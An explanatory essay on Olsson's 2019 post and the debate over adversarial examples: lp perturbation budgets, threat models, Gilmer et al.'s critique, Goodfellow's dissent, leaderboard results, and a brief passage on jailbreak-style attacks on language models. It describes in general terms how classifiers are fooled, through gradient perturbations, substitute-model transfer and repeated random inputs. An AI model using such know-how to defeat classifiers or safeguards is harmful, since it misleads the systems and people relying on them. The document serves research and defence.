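# Catherine Olsson's "Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models" (2019) and the case for studying adversarial examples

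## The post and the research it discusses

In March 2019, Catherine Olsson published "Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models", a short post for general readers about why anyone should care about adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed so that a machine-learning model will make a mistake. It might be a doctored photograph that an image classifier puts in the wrong category, or a spam email reworded to get past a filter.

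Olsson wants readers to distinguish two ways adversarial examples can matter. They pose a research problem, which people study for what its solution would teach, whether or not anyone would ever carry out the attack it describes. They can also be tools for real attackers. Judging that danger requires a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is and what they want, know and can do. An image that is ideal for the research problem may be useless to criminals, whose working methods may be too crude to interest researchers.

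### Adversarial examples and small perturbations

The definition comes from OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), an introductory post by Ian Goodfellow and five co-authors. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues adopted it in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) and pointed out that, under this definition, an input is adversarial because an attacker supplied it, and it doesn't have to look normal or resemble any other input.

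Researchers have often used "adversarial example" much more narrowly, to mean an input that the model handled correctly until somebody changed it very slightly. "Small-perturbation example" is a clearer name for this (a perturbation is a change). Interest in these examples goes back to a 2014 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. As Gilmer and colleagues recount, Szegedy's group took images that a leading classifier labelled correctly, altered the pixels a little, and got different labels for pictures that people typically couldn't tell from the originals. In the best-known case, a small, carefully calculated change to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon with high confidence.

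Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 99.9% chance of showing an airplane and a 0.1% chance of showing a cat. For each number in the image, an attacker works out whether raising or lowering it slightly would increase the cat probability. These directions come from the gradient, which an attacker with access to the model's internals can compute directly. The attacker then changes every number slightly in the direction that favors "cat" and repeats the step if necessary. Changing one number this way has almost no effect, but an image contains thousands of numbers, and the small effects add up until the label flips.

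These changes can also fool a classifier in the physical world. OpenAI showed an altered picture of a washer, printed on ordinary paper and photographed with a phone, that a classifier labelled "safe" (the kind used to store money).

### Measuring how small a change is

"Very slightly" is too vague for an experiment, so researchers put a number on it. To a computer an image is a list of values. Write x for the original list and δ for the list of changes, one per value. The lp norms are a family of measures of how large δ is, and so of how far the changed image lies from the original:

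‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance, but in thousands of dimensions. As p grows, the largest change to any single value counts for more. The limit is the l-infinity norm, which equals that largest change.

The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest lp distance the attacker is allowed. The attacker must find the change δ that makes the loss L(x + δ, y) as large as possible while keeping ‖δ‖ₚ no larger than ε. Here y is the correct label, and the loss measures how badly the model has done, as it does in training, where the aim is to reduce it. Gilmer and colleagues found this setup, with a randomly drawn starting image and a fixed lp budget, in well over fifty papers on defences, and they named it the standard rules.

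Papers that follow the standard rules usually report the model's error rate over many attacked test images. This rate is an average, so it guarantees nothing about any particular image. The attacker's search is also only approximate, so a low error rate may mean that the model is robust or merely that the search was poor.

A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If each value lies between 0 and 1, an l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to about 0.031. This is eight steps on the scale of whole numbers from 0 to 255 that image files commonly use. Changing every value by the full amount gives an l2 distance of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is the largest l2 distance possible within the budget.

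Now suppose somebody puts a small white sticker on a dark part of the scene, turning a black patch of 5 by 5 pixels white in the image. Only 25 of the 1,024 pixels change, about 2.4% of the picture, but their 75 values each move by 1, the full length of the scale. The l-infinity distance is therefore 1, about 32 times the budget. The l2 distance is √75, or about 8.7, which is about five times the largest l2 distance possible within the budget.

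Whether the sticker is the bigger change depends on the value of p. With p = 1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, the sticker is smaller, at 75 against about 96 for the full 8/255 change.

The usual distances also don't match what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of sliding an image sideways by one pixel, which a person would barely notice but which for most images is a large change under any lp norm. If a picture's left half is black and its right half is white, sliding it one pixel to the right and filling the gap with black turns a single column of 32 pixels from white to black, which changes 96 values by 1 each.

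| Change to a 32 by 32 colour image | Largest single change (l-infinity) | Straight-line distance (l2) | Sum of changes (l1) | To a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moved by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | Hard to notice |
| 5 by 5 black patch turned white | 1 | 8.66 | 75 | Obvious |
| Half-black, half-white picture moved one pixel sideways | 1 | 9.80 | 96 | Hard to notice |

Measured by l2 distance, the nearly invisible shift changes the image more than the conspicuous sticker does. A defence that holds against every change within 8/255 may therefore be a real achievement and still give no guarantee against stickers or a bumped camera.

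Researchers accept this odd measure largely because it lets them avoid judging what each altered image shows. If the allowed change is small enough, they can assume that a picture of a panda still shows a panda, and a computer can score thousands of attacks without anyone looking at the images. When an attacker uses stickers or makes a picture from scratch, somebody has to decide what the image shows.

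### What a threat model adds

A budget sets how far an attacker may go but doesn't specify who the attacker is or why they would accept the limit.

Gilmer and colleagues describe attackers by what they want, what they know, what inputs they can supply, and whether they move before or after the defender. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular error, such as a cat being classified as a dog, while in an untargeted attack any error will do. In the whitebox setting, the attacker knows the model's internals and its training data, while in the blackbox setting they can only submit inputs and see the resulting labels. The attacker may also have to start from an input they did not choose. If the attacker moves first, the defender can study the attack and respond. Otherwise, the model must withstand attacks that nobody has seen yet.

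OpenAI explains that blackbox attackers can still fool a model even though they can't compute its gradient. They can train a substitute model of their own, build adversarial examples against it, and then try those on the real target, which very often gets them wrong too.

One of the scenarios that Gilmer's group sketch involves a thief with a stolen phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face. The thief's only goal is to pass for the owner. They presumably know nothing about the model's internals and get only a few tries before the phone requires a passcode, but they can hold anything up to the camera, including a mask or a printed photograph. This rough threat model doesn't require the thief to start from a randomly chosen face and change each pixel value by no more than 0.031.

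The panda example sets a precise limit on how much the image can be changed, but it doesn't identify anyone who would gain from a computer mistaking a panda for a gibbon. A research problem doesn't need such an attacker, but an illustration of a real danger does, and Gilmer and colleagues argue that papers on defences have mostly failed to identify one.

### Olsson's post and her part in the debate

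Olsson announced the post on 26 March 2019 in a note on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the writing is about AI. The note, *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), also appeared on the affiliated Alignment Forum. This description of the post is based on the note and the published discussion, not the post's full text.

The post grew out of a lightning talk, a very short presentation, that Olsson had given twice on the question "why should we care about adversarial examples?" She wrote the post for people who miss the difference between an unsolved research problem and a real-world threat model. In her experience, machine learning experts usually know the difference, but people in media and policy often don't.

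This is one practitioner's impression rather than a measurement, but it is easy to see how the confusion could arise. A newcomer who started with OpenAI's 2017 introduction would have seen the panda and, a few lines later, a warning that attackers might use stickers or paint to make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. OpenAI also recommends adversarial examples there as a concrete problem on which AI safety researchers can make progress now. All of this is defensible, but a reader in a hurry could easily conclude that the invisible change to the panda and the paint on the stop sign are the same attack.

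Others had complained about the coverage before Olsson did. In October 2018, a contributor signing as Dan H wrote in *Alignment Newsletter #28* (Shah, 2018) that the paper by Gilmer's group was his favourite of the year because it countered much of the media coverage and laboratory publicity predicting "doom" from adversarial examples.

Olsson's kinder verdict on the experts is harder to assess. It certainly fits Nicholas Carlini, who has built and broken many such systems. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he says that making a classifier label a cat as guacamole is "not a real threat" but that it points to something fundamental about all machine-learning models, which is the distinction Olsson draws. Yet Gilmer and colleagues quote research papers, also written by experts, in which small changes of this sort "pose a great security danger" to commercial systems.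 Those experts may have known better and been following the conventions of research papers. Even so, a journalist could have found the claim in the technical literature and taken it literally, so the fault was not only the journalist's.

Olsson wrote the post to help outsiders see what kind of claim they are looking at. She says in her note that it is not really about which lines of work will pay off, so it does not recommend projects, and it is not advice to drop research on small perturbations or to fund more of it. The paper by Gilmer's group, by contrast, gives researchers several pages of recommendations. Olsson credits part of her framing, the contrast between an intellectual puzzle and an instrumental strategy, to *Embedded Curiosities*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety.

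In September 2018 Olsson was a research engineer at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, where most of Gilmer's co-authors also worked. Gilmer and co-authors thanked her in their paper for comments and discussions. That same month, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) announced a contest in which attackers could submit any clear picture of a bird or a bicycle, however they had made it. One reason it gave was that real-world adversaries often face no "small modification" constraint. The accompanying paper, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), lists her among six authors and describes the contest as a shift away from the norm-constrained attackers of most earlier work.

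Olsson had spent some months acting on the distinction by the time she explained it to journalists and policy people. The people involved formed a small circle. Goodfellow co-wrote the OpenAI introduction, the paper by Gilmer's group and the contest paper. Carlini and Tom Brown, Olsson's partner in the contest, are both in the same list of acknowledgements as Olsson. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if strangers had written them. But the complaint about overstated threats came from people who had built the field and had no obvious reason to belittle it.

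## What makes a threat model realistic

Eight months before Olsson's post, Gilmer and colleagues made the fullest case for starting from actual attackers. They repeatedly ask whether someone with the stated goal would attack in the stated way. If that person could reach the goal more easily without fooling the model, then research on fooling the model has probably missed something important about the system's security.

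### Five levels of freedom

An attacker's goal and knowledge are fairly easy to state, but the order in which the attacker and defender act needs more thought. If the attacker acts first and always alters images the same way, the defender can learn to recognise the altered images. Researchers built detectors that could work in this situation, and Carlini and David Wagner broke many of them. An attacker who can study the finished detector can switch to a different method. In spam filtering, neither side acts last, because each keeps responding to the other.

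Gilmer and his colleagues focus mainly on what inputs the attacker may submit. They distinguish five levels of restriction on those inputs and look for a real system to illustrate each.

| Level of freedom | What the attacker may submit | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered as visibly as the attacker likes, if it still shows or does the same thing | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
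| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | Hiding a command to a voice assistant in an innocent-sounding advertisement |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or function | Spam that must still advertise, or malware that must still run |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

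The boxing match is the clearest case. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with odd cropping, a thick border or a recording of a television screen, and pirates already use tricks like these. The voice assistant is a weaker example, as Gilmer's group admit. It requires a device that doesn't speak a confirmation aloud and someone in the room whose suspicion matters. If nobody is listening, the attacker can play any noise that works.

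The levels can't be strictly ranked by how much they constrain an attacker. A spam email can look suspicious as long as it delivers its advertisement, while a sound meant to fool a voice assistant must not sound suspicious but can otherwise be anything. Spammers can also compose an email or image from scratch, so they have no "original" to stay close to.

The top row is the relevant one for small-perturbation examples. Gilmer's group searched for a product or service in which an attacker would need to make an undetectable change, but found no compelling case. Subtlety often gives attackers an advantage, such as deniability or more time before anyone notices. But if an undetectable change fails, they can make a bigger one or start from a different input.

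Other researchers have since offered exceptions. Dan Hendrycks, the "Dan H" who praised the paper in Shah's newsletter, suggested people who alter their own Facebook photographs to confuse face-detection software. The idea now has a more developed form. *IPV-Bench* (2026) tests methods by which the owner of a picture adds an imperceptible change, within an l-infinity budget, to spoil any video that somebody else generates from it. Here the budget stands for something a real person wants, because the owner knows what the picture looked like and would like to keep it that way. (The person fooling the model is also the one seeking protection, which reverses the usual roles.)

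Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, answered Gilmer's group directly, using the example of ad blockers that recognise ads by their appearance. An advertising network has to get a particular ad past the blocker without the reader noticing anything odd, and it can download the blocker and study it at leisure. Tramèr and colleagues consider this a perfect match for the usual threat model, and they fooled seven ad detectors with changes readers would not notice. The match is close, but readers never see the unaltered ad, so the network only needs a picture that looks normal. A new background might work as well as an invisible change.

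These exceptions are real but narrow, and they do little for the scenarios that papers on defences usually cite.

### The standard rules and the stop sign

Gilmer's group write the standard rules as two formulas. The first is the attacker's search for the worst change within the budget:

δ_adv = arg max L(x + δ, y), over every δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The second is the error rate that papers report:

E [ 1( f(x + δ_adv) ≠ y ) ]

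The model's label for the altered image is f(x + δ_adv). The term 1(…) equals 1 if that label is wrong and 0 if it is right, and E averages this over randomly drawn images. Papers call this measure "adversarial robustness", although a lower number is better.

Finding the worst change exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method always works and researchers rely on approximate searches. Gilmer's group count 18 published defences that later work showed to be less robust than reported. They also describe a warning sign called hardness inversion, in which a defence scores better against a more powerful attacker. An attacker who knows the model's internals can always ignore that knowledge and attack as if without it, so such a result means that the search for the stronger attacker's best attack fell short. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against language models, still finds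 that many evaluations of defences lack rigour.

Better searches would fix the measurement but not the motivation. The most common motivating example in the papers is an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car doesn't recognise it. Gilmer's group criticise this scenario in detail.

The attacker presumably wants to cause a crash at an intersection, which doesn't require subtlety. A discreet change to the sign might strengthen the attack, but the attacker can also use stickers, scratches or paint. Other methods have nothing to do with machine learning, such as putting a bag over the sign, covering it with a picture of a different sign, or knocking it down. Knocking the sign down works in any light and from any angle, and people and weather already knock signs over.

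A self-driving car has to cope with missing or misleading signs even when nobody attacks it. Some intersections lack a sign they should have, some pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them, and sign detectors miss some ordinary signs. The designers need a control system that stays safe in all these cases. Gilmer's group see no obvious benefit in a classifier that resists invisible changes but reads ordinary signs less well.

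The argument is strong against the standard rules but weaker against altered signs in general. Drivers notice a sign lying in the road and somebody puts it back, but a sign that only cars misread could stay up for weeks. The claim that cars must handle missing signs is about good design and doesn't show that any particular car does so. Researchers have since tested whether altered signs fool commercial sign recognition.

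In several other scenarios, the attacker also has a plausible goal but no reason to choose the method that the researchers studied. A driver who subtly alters a licence plate to confuse a traffic camera still has to fool the person who reviews the photograph, so a glare-producing spray or fake mud is more likely to work. Someone who doctors a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount will be found out when a bank teller looks at it. An intruder at a guarded entrance would rather have a good mask, which also fools the guard, than patterned glasses that fool only the face-recognition system.

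### Attacks that change nothing, or change a lot

An attacker who is allowed to change inputs slightly can also submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer's group call this the test-set attack.

The number of random images an attacker must submit to find an error depends on the model's clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unaltered images. If clean accuracy is 95%, the attacker finds an error about once every 20 tries. Now suppose a defence makes the model more resistant to small perturbations but lowers its clean accuracy to 87%. The attacker then finds an error about once every 8 tries, so the defence has made this simpler attack easier.

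These figures are invented, but real ones are similar. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared defended models with ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The 98 models built to resist l-infinity changes of 8/255 averaged 87.49% clean accuracy, or about one error in 8 images. The best ordinary model scored 99.5%, or one error in 200. That comparison is a little unfair, since the best model may use a better design. When Bunzel matched defended models with ordinary ones of the same or similar design, the average gap was 7.59 percentage points, which puts the ordinary models at about 95%. In return for the lost accuracy, the defended models classified 53% of images correctly under a strong standard attack.

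People carry out the test-set attack for fun. Gilmer's group searched Twitter for failures of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture contains a hot dog. Users had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume, presumably with no knowledge of the model. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post about the paper, recommends planning first for an army of internet trolls trying silly things, and only later for a sophisticated adversary.

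An attacker who is willing to make visible changes has even more options. Gilmer's group showed this by attacking the leading defence for MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Aleksander Madry and colleagues had designed the defence to withstand l-infinity changes of up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had broken it within that limit despite many attempts. The new attack preserved the digit by leaving every pixel within two steps of a bright one unchanged, and it altered the rest of the image freely. People could still read the digits, but the defence failed on every image.

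A cruder attack was to draw a line across the image at a random angle. The attacker needed no access to the model's internals or training data, and the median number of queries before an error was 6.

Madry's group had never promised protection against such changes, and Gilmer's group call their own result unsurprising. But it does show that a good score under the standard rules is little evidence of how a model will fare against an attacker who only has to preserve content. Enlarging the budget wouldn't help, because the altered images are so far from the originals that a budget big enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits.

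### Goodfellow's dissent

Gilmer and his colleagues conclude that a defence which raises the error rate on ordinary inputs should be presumed to make a system less secure. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed and set out his view under his own name in the same paper.

He argues that, in ordinary use, how often people run into errors usually matters more than how many errors exist. Under attack, it usually matters more whether an error is easy to find, whether it works on many models, and whether the attacker can repeat it. He gives the example of the fast gradient sign method, which quickly alters an image by changing every pixel value by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the model's error. The resulting images occupy zero volume in the space of possible images, much as a line has no area, yet they fool most undefended models very reliably.

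Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, published in the same month as Olsson's post, turned the point into arithmetic. If a model's error rate is r, an attacker needs about 1/r tries to find a mistake. After that they can submit the same input for ever. Over m submissions, the error rate under attack is therefore about

(m − 1/r) / m

Under this formula, with the invented figures and 10,000 submissions, the model with 95% clean accuracy lasts for 20 tries and then fails on the other 9,980, an error rate of 99.8%. The model with 87% clean accuracy lasts for 8 tries, and its error rate is 99.9%. The loss of clean accuracy therefore makes almost no difference. Goodfellow calculates that to keep the attacker's success rate down to 5%, a model would need an ordinary error rate of roughly 1 in 10,000, which is probably unattainable for many tasks.

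He says that adversarial training, a common defence that trains a model on attacked images, doesn't help against the test-set attack at all and can slightly hurt. He recommends a model that keeps changing after release. His toy version remembers every input it has seen and declines to classify repeats, which no fixed model can do. He acknowledges that adding a little noise to each copy might get around this defence.

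The disagreement is largely about how much a failed attempt sets the attacker back. Suppose a system locks after five wrong attempts. With random inputs, the attacker has a 23% chance of finding an error if clean accuracy is 95%, and a 50% chance if it is 87%. Here the error rate matters a great deal, as Gilmer's group say. Goodfellow's own example is an intruder in patterned glasses who risks arrest at every attempt. By contrast, a propagandist testing fake images on a detector can upload them from anonymous accounts until one gets through, then spread that one widely. Even the intruder may be able to buy a copy of the face-recognition system and practise at home, where failed attempts carry almost no risk.

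Goodfellow also wants researchers to estimate how often attackers will turn up. In his summary of the paper, Hendrycks notes that ordinary inputs are vastly more common than hostile ones, so clean accuracy matters even if nobody tries the test-set attack. Hendrycks doesn't put a number on this, but the paper reproduces a graph that does so for a defence called adversarial logit pairing.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained a model to give similar scores to an image and its attacked version. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they reported that it classified 27.9% of images correctly under attack, against 0.7% for a model with regular training. Its accuracy on unattacked images fell slightly, to 72%. According to the graph, this method raises overall accuracy only if attackers are present more than 7.1% of the time. At 7.1%, the gain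 on attacked images equals the loss on all the others, which implies that the gain per attacked image is about 13 times the loss per ordinary one.

The method is sensible, but the 7.1% figure was soon in doubt. Later that July, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reported an attack on the released model that used up to 1,000 search steps, where the original tests had used at most 10. The model's accuracy fell to 0.6%. If the defence gains nothing under attack, using it is not justified, however common attackers are. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from other, unreleased models, so the 7.1% may have been right for those. The calculation also assumes that attackers obey the standard rules and that all errors are equally bad. Gilmer's group point out that losing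 an important email is worse than letting one piece of spam through.

### What the paper recommends

Gilmer's group ask anyone who claims a security benefit to start from a real system and, if possible, from attacks that people already carry out. Their example is a 2006 paper by D. Sculley and colleagues. Spammers were misspelling telltale words to get past filters, and Sculley's group built a filter that handled the misspellings. It still made mistakes, and spam still exists, but the work addressed something spammers were doing at the time. If a defence reduces accuracy on clean inputs, Gilmer's group want its designers to explain why the loss is acceptable in that particular system.

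They also suggest testing on held-out transformations. Researchers would list families of content-preserving changes, such as rotations, random lines and altered backgrounds, and train the model on only some of them. Its performance on the rest would give some idea of how it might handle a change nobody had anticipated. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tried a version of this on ImageNet in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They introduced four new attacks and found that existing defences provided little robustness to attacks that weren't used in training. The test has limits, since random changes are generally easier to resist than changes an attacker has optimised. Gilmer's group doubt that it would be a complete solution against an intelligent adversary.

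Finally, the classifier is only one part of a system. A voice assistant can notify its owner of every command it receives, which makes hidden commands easier to notice. Apple's face unlock checks a depth map and a heat map as well as an ordinary picture, so a printed photograph shouldn't be enough to unlock the phone. A social media site can let users report what its filter misses, and it can ban an account at the first prohibited upload. With the ban, each failed attempt loses the attacker an account even though the classifier is no better, but someone with a supply of new accounts can keep trying.

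## Why study a problem that no attacker poses

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini counts more than nine thousand papers on adversarial examples over ten years. If most of that work protects nobody from a real attacker, it needs another justification. Olsson found a way to describe one in an essay on a different subject.

### Puzzles and strategies

*Embedded Curiosities* is the last part of MIRI's series on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. The series follows an imaginary agent called Emmy, and its author admits not understanding how she weighs her options or models herself.

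Researchers had usually justified such work by the danger from advanced AI. The essay presents it as an "intellectual puzzle" rather than an "instrumental strategy", meaning a step taken to reach a practical goal. People who hear a question described as a strategy look for a direct link to a particular disaster, and here there usually isn't one. The author worries that developers will build powerful systems while still confused about what an agent is, not that a future machine will do harm by being "too Bayesian".

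MIRI praises curiosity as a means to work that is meant to help eventually. Someone who needs a practical answer soon will tend to rely on whatever shaky premises are available, and a curious person is more likely to recheck them.

Small-perturbation examples fit this description well. A researcher who finds the misclassified panda image puzzling can give that as the reason for studying it. If researchers feel obliged to name a practical use, they may cite attacks on stop signs, but then they have to explain why an attacker would alter a sign instead of knocking it down.

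The two cases differ in that MIRI's author was still looking for the right concepts, while the lp problem has a formula and a score. The score makes progress easier to see, but people can raise it for years without becoming any less confused.

### The case for a toy problem

In his summary of Olsson's post, Rohin Shah says small-perturbation examples show that models make obvious mistakes and so can't be relied on. He adds that they provide a convenient research problem that is easy to state formally, and that progress on it may later help with more realistic problems.

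The mistakes are real. In Carlini's guacamole example, the model classified the image as a tabby cat with 88% confidence before the change and as guacamole with 99% confidence afterwards.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to care about such mistakes even where there is no attacker. Suppose a system fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of turning up even one failure, so the system will probably look perfect. An adversary who searches for failures may find one quickly. If a capable adversary searches and finds none, the system is unlikely to fail by chance either.

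This reasoning extends only as far as the hunt does. A search among changes of up to 8/255 gives no information about fog.

The problem is formally convenient mostly because researchers don't have to label the attacked images by hand. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, treats the budget as a limit on how far an image can be from a labeled one and still be safely given the same label.

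This also helps explain why so many papers use the l-infinity norm. Goodfellow compared handwritten digits from MNIST, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. By straight-line distance, the closest pair of different digits, a 4 and a 9, were 2.83 apart. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 to every pixel of a 4 moved it by 4.8, although it still showed a 4. A straight-line budget big enough to include that noise would also let an attacker turn one of these 4s into a 9. By l-infinity distance, the noisy image was 0.3 from the original and the closest pair of different digits were 0.76 apart, so a budget of 0.3 can include the noise without including the wrong digit.

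Goodfellow wants the budget to be as large as possible without changing the images' correct labels. He calls it a common misconception that the changes must be small so that people won't notice them. On this view, the budget isn't a claim about attackers, so it hardly matters that Gilmer's group couldn't find one who needed an undetectable change. Their result does matter for papers that justify the same budget by talking about criminals.

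He calls the setup a toy game and the "drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is convenient. He doesn't consider it a current security problem, and he says one of the best things a researcher could do is find a practical way to measure performance in more realistic conditions.

*Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a commentary on the paper by Gilmer's group, gives less flattering reasons for the topic's popularity: the problem fits in one short equation, requires no specialist knowledge, and produces funny results. Convenience is a good reason to study fruit flies, but geneticists also had grounds to think that their findings would apply to other animals.

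Carlini and colleagues write that a model robust to lp changes isn't necessarily robust to realistic attacks, but that a model that isn't robust to lp changes will almost certainly not be robust to realistic attacks either. This is convincing if the realistic attacker can also make small changes, as someone uploading an image file can. But a thief holding a mask up to a phone can't control individual pixel values, so the phone could in principle keep the thief out and still fail the lp test.

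### The record on CIFAR-10

The best-known score in this research is accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defences with a standard set of attacks and lowers a score when a stronger attack succeeds. These are the best defences it lists from each year. No entry from 2022 set a record.

| Year | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
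|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

An ordinary model on the same list correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered images and none of the attacked ones. Madry's group produced the 2018 entry. The record-holding model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026.

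Carlini says in his talk that progress has plateaued. He recalls that in 2020, extrapolating from the results suggested something like 90% by now. Progress on the leaderboard has slowed markedly but not stopped. The best score rose by about 22 points between 2018 and 2020, and by about 8 over the next four years. The later gains also took large amounts of data. The record model trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's own training set.

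On the other hand, the loss of accuracy on unaltered images has shrunk. The 2018 model was 7.6 points worse than the ordinary one, and the record holder is only 1.1 points worse. The comparison favours the record holder, because it is a bigger model and the best ordinary models score higher still. But the smaller gap weakens the complaint that these defences must make a system noticeably worse at its normal job.

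The formal setup also makes it fairly easy to catch mistakes. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added a step to the record model that flattens small variations in its internal signals. The paper reported 75.28% accuracy under attack, which would have been a new record. But the flattening also blocks the gradient that an attacker follows. After an attack that works around the blockage, RobustBench now lists 73.10%, slightly below the original model's score.

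Carlini describes a similar case, a defence from a leading security conference. The published attack was supposed to lower the model's accuracy but raised it from 92% to 100% on a sample of images. He changed one character in the code so the search ran in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. He says he can tell within two days whether a new defence of this sort works, and he doubts that anyone can do the same for a language model.

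He develops that worry in *Position*, written with Javier Rando, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr. The four argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than lp attacks, which are still an open problem. Someone trying to get harmful instructions out of a chatbot has no natural limit on how much they can change the prompt, since any wording will do, and even people struggle to judge whether an answer is really harmful. Automated searches found the worst attacks on image classifiers, but people were still better than automated methods at attacking language models.

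They take this as a reason to keep working on toy problems, because researchers who can't solve a carefully limited problem have little hope of solving a vague one. But a decade of modest progress could also be a reason to stop. Researchers may already have done so, since the 98 CIFAR-10 defences that Bunzel took from the leaderboard in 2026 all date from 2018 to 2024.

### What carried over

A higher score on the lp problem is worth less if it holds only for lp attacks. Many early defences failed even at the lp problem, and Justin Gilmer's group had counted 18 of these by 2018. Kang's group found in 2019 that even the sounder existing defences gave little protection against kinds of attack they hadn't been trained on. That year Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks pointed to a case where training on attacked images cut a model's accuracy in simulated fog from 85.7% to 55.3%.

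The research did teach people something about models, though. Also in 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT altered images slightly so that a model would misclassify them, then relabelled each image to match the error. For example, they labelled a picture of a dog "cat" after altering it so that the model would classify it as one. To a person, the labels in the resulting dataset are wrong. But when Ilyas's group trained a new model on it, the model did well on ordinary test images with correct labels.

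The most likely explanation is that the tiny changes contained patterns that do appear with cats in photographs, although people can't see them. Ilyas and his colleagues called such patterns non-robust features, because a small change can erase or reverse them. This also helps explain why an attack built against one model often works on another, since both models may have learned the same patterns.

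Gabriel Goh tested the result by checking whether some ordinary, visible features had leaked into the new dataset. He found some leakage when the wrong labels were random, but not much when every label moved to the next category in a fixed order, and models still learned from that version. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that fooled only one model, and a new model trained on them learned nothing useful about real images. So some adversarial examples are bugs. Ilyas's group replied that they had never meant to rule this out.

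Gilmer and Hendrycks thought the finding was a special case of something researchers already knew, that models rely on superficial patterns in their data. In their example, which involved no attacker, models given only the finest detail of photographs, which looks uniformly grey to people, correctly sorted about half of them into ImageNet's thousand categories. Gilmer and Hendrycks urged their colleagues to stop fixating on small perturbations.

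Researchers could probably have reached the general principle by another route. But the wrong-label experiment depended on being able to push an image towards a chosen category without visibly changing it. Its result challenged what Ilyas's group describes as the prevailing view, that this brittleness was mostly a bug that better models would eliminate. Under the puzzle defence, research on adversarial examples is worthwhile because it can produce this kind of knowledge, even if no classifier becomes secure.

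### Two replies to Olsson

Shah strongly agreed with Olsson's post, but he didn't know how much researchers did. He had seen many papers on imperceptible changes, or on new types of adversarial example, that never really explained why anyone should study them. He suggested that the researchers might have thought of their work as a research problem but presented it differently because they believed they had to for it to be accepted.

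At least some researchers clearly distinguished research problems from real-world threats. Goodfellow did so in his 2018 lecture. A month before Olsson's post, Carlini and eight co-authors listed separate motives for building defences: to stop attackers, to test the worst case, and to see how far machines still are from human abilities. They conceded in a footnote that people may have little financial motive to attack self-driving cars. They also pointed out that a study with no security purpose still needs rules for its imaginary attacker, because otherwise no experiment could show that a defence had failed.

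However, these are prominent people from the small circle around Olsson, so their views are weak evidence about the typical author. In *Position*, Rando and his co-authors were still asking that papers state whether they study real vulnerabilities or aim at scientific understanding, and that readers judge them accordingly. This suggests that most papers did not already state their aim. Only the people who wrote those papers could confirm Shah's guess about their motives.

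John Maxwell asked how small perturbations bear on errors that turn up through selection, with no human attacker. Suppose an AI system scores 10,000 bridge designs and picks the one with the highest score, but its scoring model badly overrates one design in 1,000. A design picked at random will almost certainly be fine. But the full set contains about ten overrated designs, and the system is likely to choose one of them because their scores are too high, even though nobody tried to fool the model.

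The worst-case argument gives part of the answer. Carlini says in his talk that if someone trying to make a model deceive its user can't do it, the model is unlikely to do it by itself. The same should hold for errors found through selection, provided the attacker could have tried the same inputs. But lp robustness offers little reassurance here, because a bridge that the model overrates will rarely be a well-understood bridge with every value changed by up to 8/255.

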